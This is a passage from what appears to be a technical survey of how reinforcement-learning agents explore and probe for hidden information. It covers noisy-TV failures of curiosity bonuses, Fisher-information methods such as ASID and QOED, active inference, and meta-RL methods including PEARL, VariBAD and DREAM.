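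A bonus for unpredictable observations fails when the environment contains random noise. A television showing static is always unpredictable, so an agent can keep collecting the bonus by sitting in front of it. Rewarding the mutual information between the next observation and the hidden variables avoids this problem. If the screen has 200 pixels, each black or white at random, the next picture has an entropy of 200 bits. The entropy would still be 200 bits if the agent knew every hidden variable in the building, so the information gain is 200 − 200 = 0.

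*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. Even if the screen is off at first, an agent that happens to press a button on the remote control can create its own supply of noise.

In an experiment in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent explored a 30-by-30 grid. Half the squares gave predictable observations, and the other half produced 200 new random binary digits at every visit. The agent started at the edge of the random half. After 35,000 steps with a prediction-error bonus, its world model had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half, which is close to the error of about 7.07 that even a perfect model would have on the random half.

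The harm from a novelty bonus can be milder. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy television in one room of a grid. An agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as a comparison agent did, and continued to do so after finding the goal. But its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the comparison agent.

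Herrmann and colleagues describe two fixes. The first, from 1991, rewards learning progress, the rate at which the model's errors fall. The agent then earns nothing for watching static or for observing anything too complicated for the model to learn. The second, from 1995, rewards the distance between the model's probabilities before and after each observation. With correct Bayesian updates, the average of that distance equals the information gain. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the change as a move from rewarding what surprises the agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. Both rewards disappear once nothing is left to learn, so in a fully learnable environment the ordinary task reward eventually dominates.

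### Information that changes no decision

Information gain ignores noise, but it counts every bit about the hidden variables equally, whether or not the task depends on it. Suppose the agent facing the two doors has time for one probe, at a penalty of 1. It can find out either which of four equally likely colours the back wall is or where the tiger is. The colour gives 2 bits and the tiger's location gives 1, so an agent rewarded for information gain would check the wall. The value of information, measured in reward, is 0 for the colour and 55 for the tiger's location.

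Adding the task reward helps only if α is small enough. Checking the colour and then guessing a door is worth $-46 + 2\alpha$, while locating the tiger and opening the other door is worth $9 + \alpha$. The agent checks the colour whenever α is above 55, so a weight of 60, which produced perfect listening in the earlier game, fails here.

More experience doesn't necessarily fix this. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) constructs an agent that already knows how the hidden states change and what reward each one gives, but not how often each state produces each observation. The agent prefers a worse action because it leads to many distinct observations. When there are more than about twice as many possible observations as episodes, the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

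The obvious remedy is to reward information only about variables the task depends on, which assumes that someone knows which ones those are. (Information rewards also appear in DREAM and MetaCURE, two methods that train agents across many environments.)

### Fisher information and physical parameters

Robotics offers a natural short list of relevant variables, such as mass, friction and stiffness. These are continuous, and computing the entropy of a belief over many of them at once is expensive. Engineers often use Fisher information instead, which measures the data's sensitivity to a parameter. If the next state is $f_\theta(s,a)$ plus normal noise with variance σ², the Fisher information about a single parameter θ over an episode of $H$ steps is

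$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(s_h,a_h)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right].$$

No unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below $1/F$, a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound. In the picture-straightening task, moving the control $u$ pixels turns the picture $ku$ degrees, so the derivative of the angle with respect to $k$ is $u$. If the agent reads the angle with a standard error of 1 degree, the Fisher information about $k$ is $u^2$, so doubling the length of the probe halves the error in the estimate of $k$.

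*ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward for gaining information to choose a robot's first movements. Its premise is that a probe often needs much less precision than the task. To hit a ball to a chosen spot, a robot must know the ball's mass, but almost any contact will reveal it. A policy that explores well in a rough simulation should therefore also explore well in reality, even if a policy trained for the task in that simulation would fail in reality.

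ASID works in three stages:

1. In simulation, the robot learns an exploration policy that makes the Cramér–Rao bound as small as possible, on average over a range of plausible parameters. With several parameters, $F$ is a matrix and the bound on the total squared error is the trace of its inverse.
2. The real robot runs this policy for one episode. An optimiser then searches for the parameters that make the simulator reproduce the recorded movement when it replays the same actions.
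3. The robot learns the task in the corrected simulator and performs it in reality without further training.

In a simulated golf task with grass, sand and gravel, ASID's exploration policy learned to hit the ball into all three regions, since each has its own friction. A rival method that used a learned estimator to reward information mostly left the ball where it started. In simulated ball-striking, ASID hit the target 28% of the time, compared with about 11% after random exploration.

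On a real robot arm, ASID balanced a rod of unknown mass distribution in 6 of 9 attempts. It did worst when the rod's centre of mass was near the middle, where the data left the parameters ambiguous. A policy that had trained on many simulated rods but did no probing failed all 9. In a small game of shuffleboard, where each shot shifts the wax on the board and changes its friction, ASID scored 7 out of 10 and the policy without probing scored 3. These real-world trials are few, and they show only that probing beats not probing. The simulated comparison with random exploration is more direct evidence on whether Fisher information is the best guide to probing.

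### Choosing which parameters to learn

ASID estimates only a few parameters, which people chose. Yu and colleagues simulate robots with 31 to 119 parameters, and the data contain little information about many of them. Their method, Quasi-Optimal Experimental Design (QOED), selects parameters while the robot explores. It first estimates all the parameters by matching simulated movements to the recorded ones, then computes the Fisher matrix at that estimate. Each eigenvector of the matrix gives a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much information the data contain about that combination. QOED drops the combinations with small eigenvalues, then picks individual parameters that contribute strongly to the remaining combinations without duplicating one another.

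Simply ignoring the dropped parameters would overstate what the robot has learned. When a robot slides a box at constant speed, the resistance depends on mass multiplied by friction, so a heavy smooth box feels like a light rough one. Let $k$ stand for the selected parameters and $n$ for the rest. QOED rewards only the information about $k$ that remains after allowing for uncertainty about $n$:

$$F_{kk} - F_{kn}F_{nn}^{-1}F_{nk}.$$

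If mass and friction each have a Fisher information of 4 and the term linking them is 3.8, the robot seems to have 4 units of information about mass. After the correction, it has $4 - 3.8^2/4 = 0.39$. QOED adds the trace of the corrected matrix to the task reward as a bonus.

Yu and colleagues prove that the policy that maximises this bonus collects at least $(1-\beta)/(1+\eta)$ of the largest total Fisher information any policy could collect. Here η is the largest possible ratio of information about the dropped parameters to information about the selected ones, and β measures how strongly the two groups are linked. If η is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the guarantee is 40%. The guarantee does not cover reward. It is also measured against total information about every parameter, and maximising that total did worse than QOED in the experiments.

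Those experiments covered a robotic hand, as well as a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a wheeled vehicle, each on flat and rough ground. After exploring with QOED, the robots predicted their own movements with 35% less error than after maximising total information, and 22% less than with a version that selected parameters but skipped the correction. The parameter estimates had mostly similar errors under all three methods, but QOED did better because it was more accurate on the parameters that mattered for prediction. For the humanoid, it selected 16 of 119 parameters, and these accounted for 53% of the prediction error.

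In one test, a real robot arm had to work out the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, pick the one with the highest friction and balance the stack. A 2 cm error in the centre of mass was enough to topple it.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| QOED with a learned model of the dynamics | 89% |
| QOED with a physics-based model | 42% |
| Selected parameters, no correction | 17% |
| Total information about all parameters | 8% |

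The 42% and 8% rates are best read as approximate, because Yu and colleagues describe 18 trials per method and neither rate gives a whole number of trials, but the gap is still large. QOED measured mass and inertia first and friction afterwards, while the uncorrected version tried to judge mass by lifting a cube without allowing for friction. The pattern was similar for a wheeled robot with a broken axle or a trailer full of rocks. QOED spent 52.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction before moving on to the wheels and the outside force, while the other two versions spent almost 90% on mass and friction.

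The uncorrected version stands in for earlier work such as ASID, but results against it may not apply to ASID itself because the two use different objectives. The uncorrected version maximises the trace of the Fisher matrix, which can be large even if one parameter remains completely unknown. ASID minimises the trace of the inverse, which heavily penalises leaving a parameter unknown and already corrects for links among the parameters it includes. QOED also selects parameters that can be estimated from the data, which are not always the ones the task needs. In cartpole, for example, QOED could reward the agent for measuring the pole even if the result wouldn't change the best policy. The method also needs a list of physical parameters to start from, which many environments don't supply.

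### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of behaviour that came out of neuroscience, makes information gain part of the agent's basic objective. The agent describes its goals as a probability distribution $\tilde p(o)$ over the observations it prefers, and chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \tilde p(o)\right] - \text{information gain}.$$

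The first term serves as the reward. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) divides information gain into two kinds: information about the current hidden state (is there milk in my tea?) and information about the parameters of the agent's model (what does milky tea taste like?). *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) adds a third kind, information about the model's structure.

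Schwartenbeck and colleagues built agents that each had only one of the first two drives and compared them in a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm always gave one food pellet, and the other gave four with an unknown probability. Each experiment lasted 32 trials.

In the first version, the risky arm's reward probability stayed fixed and the maze contained no clues. The parameter-exploring agent tried the risky arm early and stayed with it if it gave a reward 85% of the time. The state-exploring agent had no hidden state to investigate and avoided the risky arm because its outcome was ambiguous, so it never learned how often the arm gave a reward. In the second version, the risky arm switched at random between good and bad from trial to trial, and a cue elsewhere in the maze showed which it was. The state-exploring agent visited the cue and collected the most reward, while anything the parameter-exploring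 agent learned about the arm was out of date by the next trial. When a cue was present and the arm stayed the same, both agents did well and outperformed one that explored at random.

The simulations show what each term contributes, since the agents differ in little else, but not that an agent needs two separate drives. A Bayes-adaptive agent holds a single joint belief over states and parameters, and plans to learn about whichever will increase its expected reward.

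Another reason the state-exploring agent avoids the risky arm is a peculiarity of its objective. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) shows that minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising ordinary information gain only if the agent's beliefs are exact and the outcome of each plan is certain. Otherwise the agent favours observations that are predictable as well as informative.

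The main criticism of active inference is that its drive to explore is there by construction, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) conclude in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. Supporters say curiosity follows from a single principle, that agents minimise free energy, and count this as an advantage over bonuses that designers add by hand. For an observation the agent has already made, free energy is low when the new belief explains the observation well and stays close to the old belief. If the same formula covers future observations, it still penalises changes in belief, so an agent that minimises it will seek its goals while learning as little as possible. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain, so minimising it favours exploration.

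They don't dispute that the term is useful, and they propose another objective that keeps it, based on the gap between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. The debate continued in 2026, when *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) criticized existing methods for relying mostly on specially engineered procedures to choose plans. The criticism means that someone building an agent with active inference must still choose $B$ and α.

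### Why a fixed weight fails

Kandemir and Çelikok show that no fixed α is safe for an agent learning how its actions work. Suppose early bad luck makes the best action look worse than it is. The bonus brings the agent back to that action only if it is at least as large as the error in the agent's estimate. With $n$ observations, the typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but information gain, and with it the bonus, shrinks as $1/n$. Going from 100 observations to 10,000 makes the error 10 times smaller and the bonus about 100 times smaller. Eventually the bonus is too small to correct the mistake, and the agent abandons the best action for good.

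This can provably happen in an environment with only four states, two actions and two steps per episode. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total of reward and bonus has at least a 1 in 24 chance of choosing the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The standard active inference agent avoids this problem because it picks actions partly at random, but it never stops making random mistakes. Both agents lose reward in proportion to the number of episodes.

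Taking the square root of the information gain and multiplying it by the range of possible future rewards fixes the bonus. The total loss then grows only as the square root of the number of steps. But if the task stays the same, this guarantee gets worse as the number of possible next states rises, and it is no better than that of Bayes-UCBVI, an established method that bases its bonus on uncertainty about future reward.

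The repaired bonus works better than Bayes-UCBVI's when the goals keep changing in response to what the agent has learned. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but an adversary who has seen the agent's data can pick goals for which the agent's estimates happen to be wrong. The agent's losses then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. Information gain doesn't depend on the goal, so the repaired bonus covers all goals at once, and losses still grow only as the square root of the number of episodes. The same guarantee applies to an agent that sets its own goals from its experience.

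## How do agents learn to probe by training in many environments?

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains in many environments that differ in some hidden way, and it learns from ordinary task reward how to adapt within a new one. If probing early in a run leads to more reward later, training can make probing part of the policy. The designer can therefore avoid deciding which information to reward and by how much, as they would have to if they rewarded the agent directly for gaining information.

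### The training loop

Researchers worked out most of the basic methods between 2016 and 2021. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put them into a common mathematical framework. The designer starts with a distribution $p(M)$ over decision processes. These usually share the same kind of observations and the same episode length, but can differ in their dynamics, rewards and starting states. Training repeats four steps:

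1. Draw an environment from the distribution without telling the agent which one it is.
2. Let a policy with memory act there for one or more episodes.
3. Add up the reward from the whole run, including any steps the agent spent probing.
4. Adjust the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, then clear the memory and draw another environment.

Afterwards, the designer tests the agent in environments it has never met.

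The memory is usually a recurrent neural network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. In RL², a method from 2016, the network also receives the agent's previous action and reward. The network's weights stay fixed during testing, so the agent holds everything it learns about a new environment in its memory. MAML instead learns starting weights that a little further training can adapt to a new task. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *VariBAD* that methods like MAML don't directly account for the starting policy's need to explore.

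If $\tau_{:t}$ is the agent's history up to step $t$ and $H^+$ is the number of steps in the whole run, the loop looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right], \qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,\tau_{:t}).$$

The best such policy is also optimal in the Bayes-adaptive MDP with prior $p(M)$. The agent learns it through training instead of by planning over beliefs.

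The machine with two levers shows how training in many environments can produce probing. Over ten pulls, trying the uncertain lever first earns 5.05 on average, compared with 5 for using only the safe one. Training therefore favours the trial pull, even though the agent gets no reward for the information itself.

However, the learning signal is weak. Returns from trying the uncertain lever first have a standard deviation of 1.65, so even after 1,000 machines the uncertainty in their average is about as large as the 0.05 advantage. This is one reason meta-reinforcement learning needs so much training.

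### Learning which block is heaviest

In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Denil, Agrawal and colleagues showed experimentally that probing can emerge from training. They gave an agent four simulated blocks of equal size and asked it to find the heaviest. At each step, the agent could push one block upwards with a fixed force or name its answer. It received a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative one for a wrong answer or running out of time. The masses changed in every episode and were unrelated to the blocks' appearance, so the agent could learn them only by pushing.

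Denil and colleagues trained a standard recurrent network with an existing learning algorithm and gave no bonus for gathering information. Probing delayed the agent's answer, and the discount factor reduced the reward for later answers. With γ = 0.95, a correct answer loses 5% of its value for each step the agent waits, and about 40% over ten steps.

A parameter β controlled the difficulty. The heavy block had an average mass of $\beta/(\beta+1)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three light blocks averaged $1/(\beta+1)$. These averages are 0.91 and 0.09 for β = 10, but 0.75 and 0.25 for β = 3. In the easy version, agents tended to answer as soon as they found a heavy block. In harder versions, they strongly preferred to push every block before answering. A single trained agent also took longer in episodes where the two heaviest blocks had similar masses. An algorithm designed for the problem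 would behave in roughly the same way, though nobody had told the agents how the problem was structured.

In a second task, agents knocked down towers to find out how many separate rigid pieces each contained. In both tasks, agents answered more accurately after their own learned probes than after random ones. Probing was easier than in a real experiment, since the agents identifying the heaviest block could apply a force directly and didn't have to control a hand.

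### PEARL: sample a guess about the task

The recurrent policy in RL² has to learn two things from reward alone: how to infer which environment it is in, and what to do there. PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced, gives the inference to a separate network. This network describes the task with a short list of numbers $z$. It reads each transition $c_n$, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and produces a normal distribution over $z$. Multiplying these distributions gives the belief:

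$$q(z\mid c_{1:N}) \propto \prod_{n=1}^{N}\Psi(z\mid c_n).$$

The order of the transitions doesn't matter, because the task stays fixed while the agent collects them. Each transition narrows the agent's belief about the task. For example, the belief has a quarter as much variance after four equally informative transitions as it does after one.

At the start of an episode, PEARL draws one value of $z$ from its belief and acts on it until the episode ends. It then updates the belief with the new transitions and draws again. This is posterior sampling, except that the agent has learned the set of hypotheses from its training tasks. The inference network is trained to improve another network's predictions of future reward, with a penalty for storing unnecessary detail.

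PEARL can also learn from experience collected by earlier versions of its policy. On six simulated locomotion benchmarks, it needed 20 to 100 times fewer training samples than previous methods, and its final performance was 50–100% better on five of them.

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a task where a robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it was close. PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average. A version that replaced the distribution over $z$ with a single best guess could not solve the task, because it could not try different hypotheses from one episode to the next. During training, however, the robot received a continuous reward that guided it towards each goal, so the experiment shows that PEARL can search when rewards are sparse, but not that it can learn to search from sparse rewards.

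### VariBAD: act on the whole belief

PEARL uses one guess about the environment per episode, so it can't plan a route that checks several possibilities efficiently. VariBAD gives the policy a belief about which environment it is in. A recurrent encoder reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ and outputs the mean and variance of a distribution $q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})$, where $m$ is a learned description of the environment. The policy receives this distribution and the current state, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the belief is.

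To train the encoder, Zintgraf and colleagues add a decoder, which uses $m$ to predict states and rewards. The full objective is

$$\max_{\phi,\theta,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\Big[J+\lambda\left(\text{ELBO}_0+\text{ELBO}_1+\dots+\text{ELBO}_{H^+}\right)\Big],$$

$$\text{ELBO}_t=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\left[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\right]-\text{KL}\left(q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\right).$$

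Here φ, θ and ψ are the weights of the encoder, decoder and policy, and $J$ is the expected return over the whole run. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, a standard training target for approximate Bayesian inference. Its first term is large when the belief at step $t$ predicts the entire run well, including steps the agent hasn't yet taken. This trains the encoder to infer what places the agent hasn't visited are like. The second term penalises large changes from the previous belief, so the belief should change only when that improves the predictions.

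The weight λ balances prediction and reward. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues train the encoder only on prediction and the policy only on reward, which removes the need to tune λ. The policy gets no bonus for gathering information. During testing, the agent uses only the encoder and the policy and does no planning.

In a 5-by-5 grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD learned to search the possible squares systematically. When it visited an empty square, its predicted chance of reward there dropped to zero. From the third episode onwards, it matched an agent that was given the goal's location. The exact Bayes-optimal policy matched that agent from the second episode, and posterior sampling took six episodes to match it.

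Zintgraf and colleagues also tested four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body had to run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed, or cope with unknown physical parameters. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and VariBAD performed nearly as well as a policy that was given the task. PEARL performed well only from the third episode.

### When exploration looks useless

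These benchmarks leave out an important kind of probe, an action that is useful only for the information it gives. If the hidden variable is the target speed, for example, the agent can explore by running at different speeds, which it has to learn anyway. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built tasks that require purely informative actions, and found that agents trained on reward alone often failed to learn them.

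The cause is a circular problem. Exploration looks useless until the agent knows how to use what it finds, but the agent can't learn to use information that it never collects. Consider again the two doors and the sign that names the safe one. Reading the sign gives −1, the safe door gives 10 and the tiger's door gives −100. Suppose the agent can also walk away for 0. If $p$ is the probability that it follows the sign correctly, reading the sign and then opening a door is worth

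$$-1+10p-100(1-p)=110p-101.$$

An untrained agent has $p=0.5$ and an expected return of −46 from reading the sign and opening a door, so training teaches it to walk away. Reading the sign is better than walking away only once $p$ is above about 0.92. But the agent can improve $p$ only by reading signs and opening doors, which early training discourages.

### DREAM: learn the task first, then the probes

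Liu and colleagues avoid this circular dependency with a method called DREAM. They give each training environment a label μ, which can be a unique number. The agent sees the label during training but not during testing. DREAM uses the label in two ways.

The first is to train the exploitation policy, which does the task. An encoder $F(z\mid\mu)$ turns the label into a code $z$, and the policy learns to act on the code without any exploration. In the door problem, it could learn from experience that environment 17 has a safe left door. Together, the encoder and policy maximise

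$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{task}}(z;\mu)\right]-\lambda I(z;\mu),$$

where $V^{\text{task}}$ is the expected return and $I$ is mutual information. In this formula, λ sets the penalty for keeping information about the label. The code should therefore retain the location of the safe door but drop the colour of the walls.

DREAM also uses the code to train a separate exploration policy. A decoder $q(z\mid\tau)$ tries to work out the code from what the exploration policy has seen, and each step earns

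$$r_t^{\text{exp}}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim F(z\mid\mu)}\left[\log\frac{q(z\mid\tau_{:t+1})}{q(z\mid\tau_{:t})}\right]-c.$$

The fraction is the probability of the correct code after the step divided by its probability before, and $c$ is a small penalty for each step. If the code can take three equally likely values and a sign reveals the right one, the probability rises from 1/3 to 1. The agent's reward is then $\ln 3 - c$, where $\ln 3$ is about 1.1. Reading the sign again gives a reward of only $-c$. When the rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the total depends only on how much the agent has learned by the end and how long it took.

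This reward measures information gain, but only about variables that affect the task. The exploration policy can earn it before the exploitation policy performs well. No label is available during testing, so the decoder produces the code from the exploration record.

### What DREAM learned to do

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach one of four goals in a grid. Four coloured buses each led near a different goal, and which bus led to which goal varied between environments. Four grey buses led nowhere useful. The coloured buses have 24 possible arrangements, or 4.6 bits of information. The grey buses add another 4.6 bits that the agent never needs. DREAM rode the coloured buses and ignored the grey ones. Without the penalty on $z$, it wasted its exploration on the grey buses and got low returns.

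Another version of the grid contained a map of the bus routes, and DREAM learned to visit it. In both versions, DREAM was optimal after a million training steps. Two methods that trained exploration and exploitation together, E-RL² and IMPORT, earned no more reward than an agent that did not explore at all, and VariBAD took about three million steps to reach that same low level. Liu and colleagues also calculated that even the best possible result for PEARL's posterior sampling was below the optimum. An agent using posterior sampling ignores the map for the same reason it ignores a sign naming the safe door.

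In a cooking task, the agent had to check which ingredients were in which fridges before following a recipe. DREAM performed almost optimally, including on an arrangement it hadn't trained on, while E-RL² had 3.8 times lower returns. In a 3D task, a sign on the far side of a barrier showed the colour of the object to collect. The right object gave a reward of 1 and the wrong one gave −1. Only DREAM learned to walk round the barrier and read the sign. The methods that trained exploration and exploitation together learned to avoid all the objects, like the agent that walks away from the doors.

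Liu and colleagues prove that the circular problem can greatly increase the number of samples an agent needs. In a simple family of problems with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $|\mathcal{M}|$ environments and $H$ steps, RL² needs at least on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H|\mathcal{M}|$ times as many samples as DREAM to learn the best exploration policy.

DREAM has a narrower aim than VariBAD. It sets aside a whole episode for exploration, in which it penalizes time but doesn't count lost task reward. VariBAD counts the reward at every step, so it can learn that a probe isn't worth making. DREAM also needs someone to label the training environments, which is easy in a simulator or a factory with numbered test kitchens, but harder when an environment changes without notice.

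### MetaCURE: compare two predictions

MetaCURE, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, also trains separate policies for exploration and exploitation, but it measures information through predictions. One model predicts the next state and reward from the agent's history $c_{:t}$. Another also knows the task's identity κ. The exploration policy earns the difference between their errors:

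$$r_{\text{int}}=-\log p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid c_{:t},a_t)+\log p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid\kappa,s_t,a_t).$$

A step earns a large bonus if its result is hard to predict without knowing the task but easy to predict for a model that is given the task. As with other rewards for information gain, random noise earns almost nothing. In a navigation test with a noisy region, the informed model's average error there was 1.312 late in training, but the average bonus was −0.006, so the agent stopped visiting the region. Early in training, the informed model improves faster than the uninformed one, so the bonus acts more like ordinary curiosity and sends the agent to unfamiliar places.

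MetaCURE's experiments used sparse rewards in both training and testing, while PEARL's navigation experiment used them only in testing. MetaCURE outperformed PEARL, VariBAD and RL² on several locomotion tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and did far worse without its bonus. When the hidden variable was a target walking speed, MetaCURE swept through the possible speeds in its first episode, while PEARL tried to hold one speed for the whole episode.

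MetaCURE has no equivalent of DREAM's compressed code, so its bonus would still reward the agent for learning where the grey buses go. Zhang and colleagues also give the exploration policy some task reward, which improved results in a running task. This can steer the agent towards useful information, but the bonus still rewards it for learning useless facts.

### Learning to probe physical objects

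Before DREAM and MetaCURE, Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, applied a similar idea to unknown physics. Their agent starts each run with a short probing phase. A network compresses the result into a few numbers, which a separate task policy then uses. The probing policy earns

$$R=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}\right],$$

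where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the error of a model that predicts movement without the probe and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$ is the error of a model that has seen its result.

For this to work, the prediction data must depend on the hidden variables. Zhou and colleagues therefore put different environments in the same state, took the same action in each, and recorded how the results differed. No model can predict those differences from the state and action alone.

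The experiments used two simulated robots. Striker, a robot arm, had to hit an object of unknown mass and damping to a target. Hopper, a one-legged robot, had eight unknown values for body masses, joint damping and ground friction. In environments with new values, the probing agents outperformed several standard methods and did about as well as agents that knew the true values.

This method needs no list of physical parameters, unlike QOED, the 2026 method that selects parameters by Fisher information. Liu and colleagues object that predicting movement is an inefficient goal when only a few aspects of the dynamics matter to the task. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this problem by collecting most of the prediction data with a policy trained for the task, so the predictions concern situations likely to occur in the task.

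In *Active physical inference via reinforcement learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the designers chose what the agent should find out. The agent could grab and move four discs in a simulated box. One version earned reward for reducing its uncertainty about the discs' masses, and another for reducing its uncertainty about the forces between them. In new worlds, the agents gained an average of 3.1 bits of information about the property they were rewarded for learning about and 2.7 bits about the other. Their probes were only slightly selective, perhaps because almost any movement of the discs reveals something about both properties.

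Li and colleagues compared these agents with people from an earlier experiment. People who wanted to know the masses often shook the discs or knocked them together, while people who wanted to know the forces slowly brought two discs close. The agents showed hints of the same pattern, as the one seeking masses most often chose a bouncing motion and the one seeking forces most often chose a smooth one. But the comparison used only ten test episodes per agent. The reward also came from an accurate physics simulator that could test every possible combination of masses and forces, which a robot in an unfamiliar place would not have.

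### Learning to look

A robot often needs to find information that is already visible somewhere, such as the time on a clock or the colour of a block behind a wall. Dass, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Look*, train one policy to find such information and another to use it. Their method, DISaM, has three stages:

1. The manipulation policy learns from human demonstrations and receives the correct hidden information, such as which drink to serve.
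2. The looking policy learns by reinforcement learning to find that information with a camera, while an encoder learns to interpret the images. The looking policy's reward is $\alpha-\beta D$, where $D$ measures how much the manipulation policy's actions differ from those it would choose with the correct information, and α and β are constants.
3. When the robot is working, several encoders interpret the same image. If their answers lead to different actions, the robot looks for more information. Otherwise, it carries on with the task.

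This is close to the value of information. The looking policy gets no extra reward for finding a fact that wouldn't change the robot's actions, and the robot looks again only when its uncertainty affects what it should do next. The robot can also alternate between looking and acting, while DREAM does all its exploring first.

Dass and colleagues tested DISaM on three simulated tasks and two with a real robot, and it did better than the alternatives on all five. In one simulated task, the camera had to move around a wall to see which block the robot should pick up, and DISaM succeeded in about 48 of 50 attempts. In a real task, the robot checked a clock to choose a drink, then looked at the table to see where to serve it. An agent that learned to look and to manipulate objects together rarely used its camera, even though it received extra rewards for completing parts of the task. This fits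 the circular problem that Liu and colleagues described.

DISaM's separation of looking from manipulating works best when the two use different movements, as with a camera and an arm. This excludes many of the probes that Denil and colleagues studied, where the agent has to push an object to learn about it. The looking policy also has no memory, so it can't combine observations over time.

### Outside the training distribution

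Most tests of these methods use new examples of a familiar kind of environment. PEARL searched for new goals on the same semicircle as in training, and DREAM's unfamiliar kitchen contained familiar ingredients in a new arrangement. Good results show that an agent can find the value of a hidden variable it has trained on, but they are little evidence of whether it would probe for a new kind of variable.

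The main limit of this approach is that agents learn probes suited to the environments in their training distribution. In the easy version of Denil and colleagues' task (β = 10), there is only a 0.3% chance that any of the three light blocks has a mass above 0.5, so stopping at the first block above that mass is nearly always safe. In the hard version (β = 3), the chance is 33%, so an agent that trained only on the easy version and kept the same rule would often stop too early.

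The distribution of training environments also determines where the agent looks. In VariBAD's grid, the goal never appeared in the squares around the start, so an agent had no reason to search them. If someone put the goal there after training, the agent would search elsewhere first and might find every expected square empty, which never happened in training.

Zintgraf and colleagues expect that in such cases the encoder's belief will be wrong, and the policy won't have learned how to act on a belief unlike those in training. They suggest, but did not test, using the decoder's prediction errors to detect an unfamiliar environment, then training further or planning explicitly.

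An agent may also fail to detect that it needs to probe. When Dass and colleagues added enough noise to DISaM's camera images, the encoders became too confident in wrong answers and the robot took the wrong actions. DISaM looks for more information only when its encoders disagree, so it doesn't look when they are all confident in the same wrong answer.

An obvious response is to train on a much wider range of environments. Hoppmann and Scholz trace the field's development towards the Adaptive Agent, a large system from Google DeepMind. Its training included an automated curriculum, which selects tasks to suit the agent's progress, and distillation, in which one network learns from another. They note that large general-purpose models increasingly adapt in ways that researchers once had to train for specifically, but argue that it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning without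 precise definitions and measures.

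## How can an agent discover a hidden cause that its model lacks?

An agent that has trained in many environments can learn to measure a familiar quantity, such as a mass, because its model includes a variable for it. A cause that the model has no variable for is harder to discover, because Bayes' rule can't give it any probability.

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a farming agent that has grown barley for several seasons and thinks it knows the best seed and fertiliser. One year, much of the crop comes out deformed. The cause is a fungus that spreads in high temperatures, and the remedy is fungicide, but the agent's model contains neither. Further planting would improve its estimates of what seed and fertiliser do, but would probably never lead it to the idea of a fungus. The agent has to change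 its model by adding a variable for the fungus, an action for applying fungicide, and links between these and the rest of the model.

### Watching and intervening

An agent can use experiments to find out that its model is missing something. The basic tool is an intervention, in which the agent sets a variable's value instead of just observing it. Intervening and observing can produce different results when a confounder, or hidden common cause, is present.

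Suppose a generator in a locked room powers both a lamp and an automatic door, and runs half the time. While it runs, the lamp is lit 90% of the time and the door is open 90% of the time. While it is off, both figures are 10%. Apart from the generator, nothing links the lamp and the door. A robot that can see only the lamp and the door starts by watching. When the lamp is lit, the generator is running with probability 0.9, so

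$$P(\text{open}\mid\text{lit}) = 0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82.$$

When the lamp is dark, the door is open only 18% of the time, so the lamp looks like a good way to open the door. The robot then switches the lamp on itself, at moments it picks at random. The generator is running at half of those moments, so

$$P(\text{open}\mid do(\text{lit})) = 0.5\times0.9 + 0.5\times0.1 = 0.5.$$

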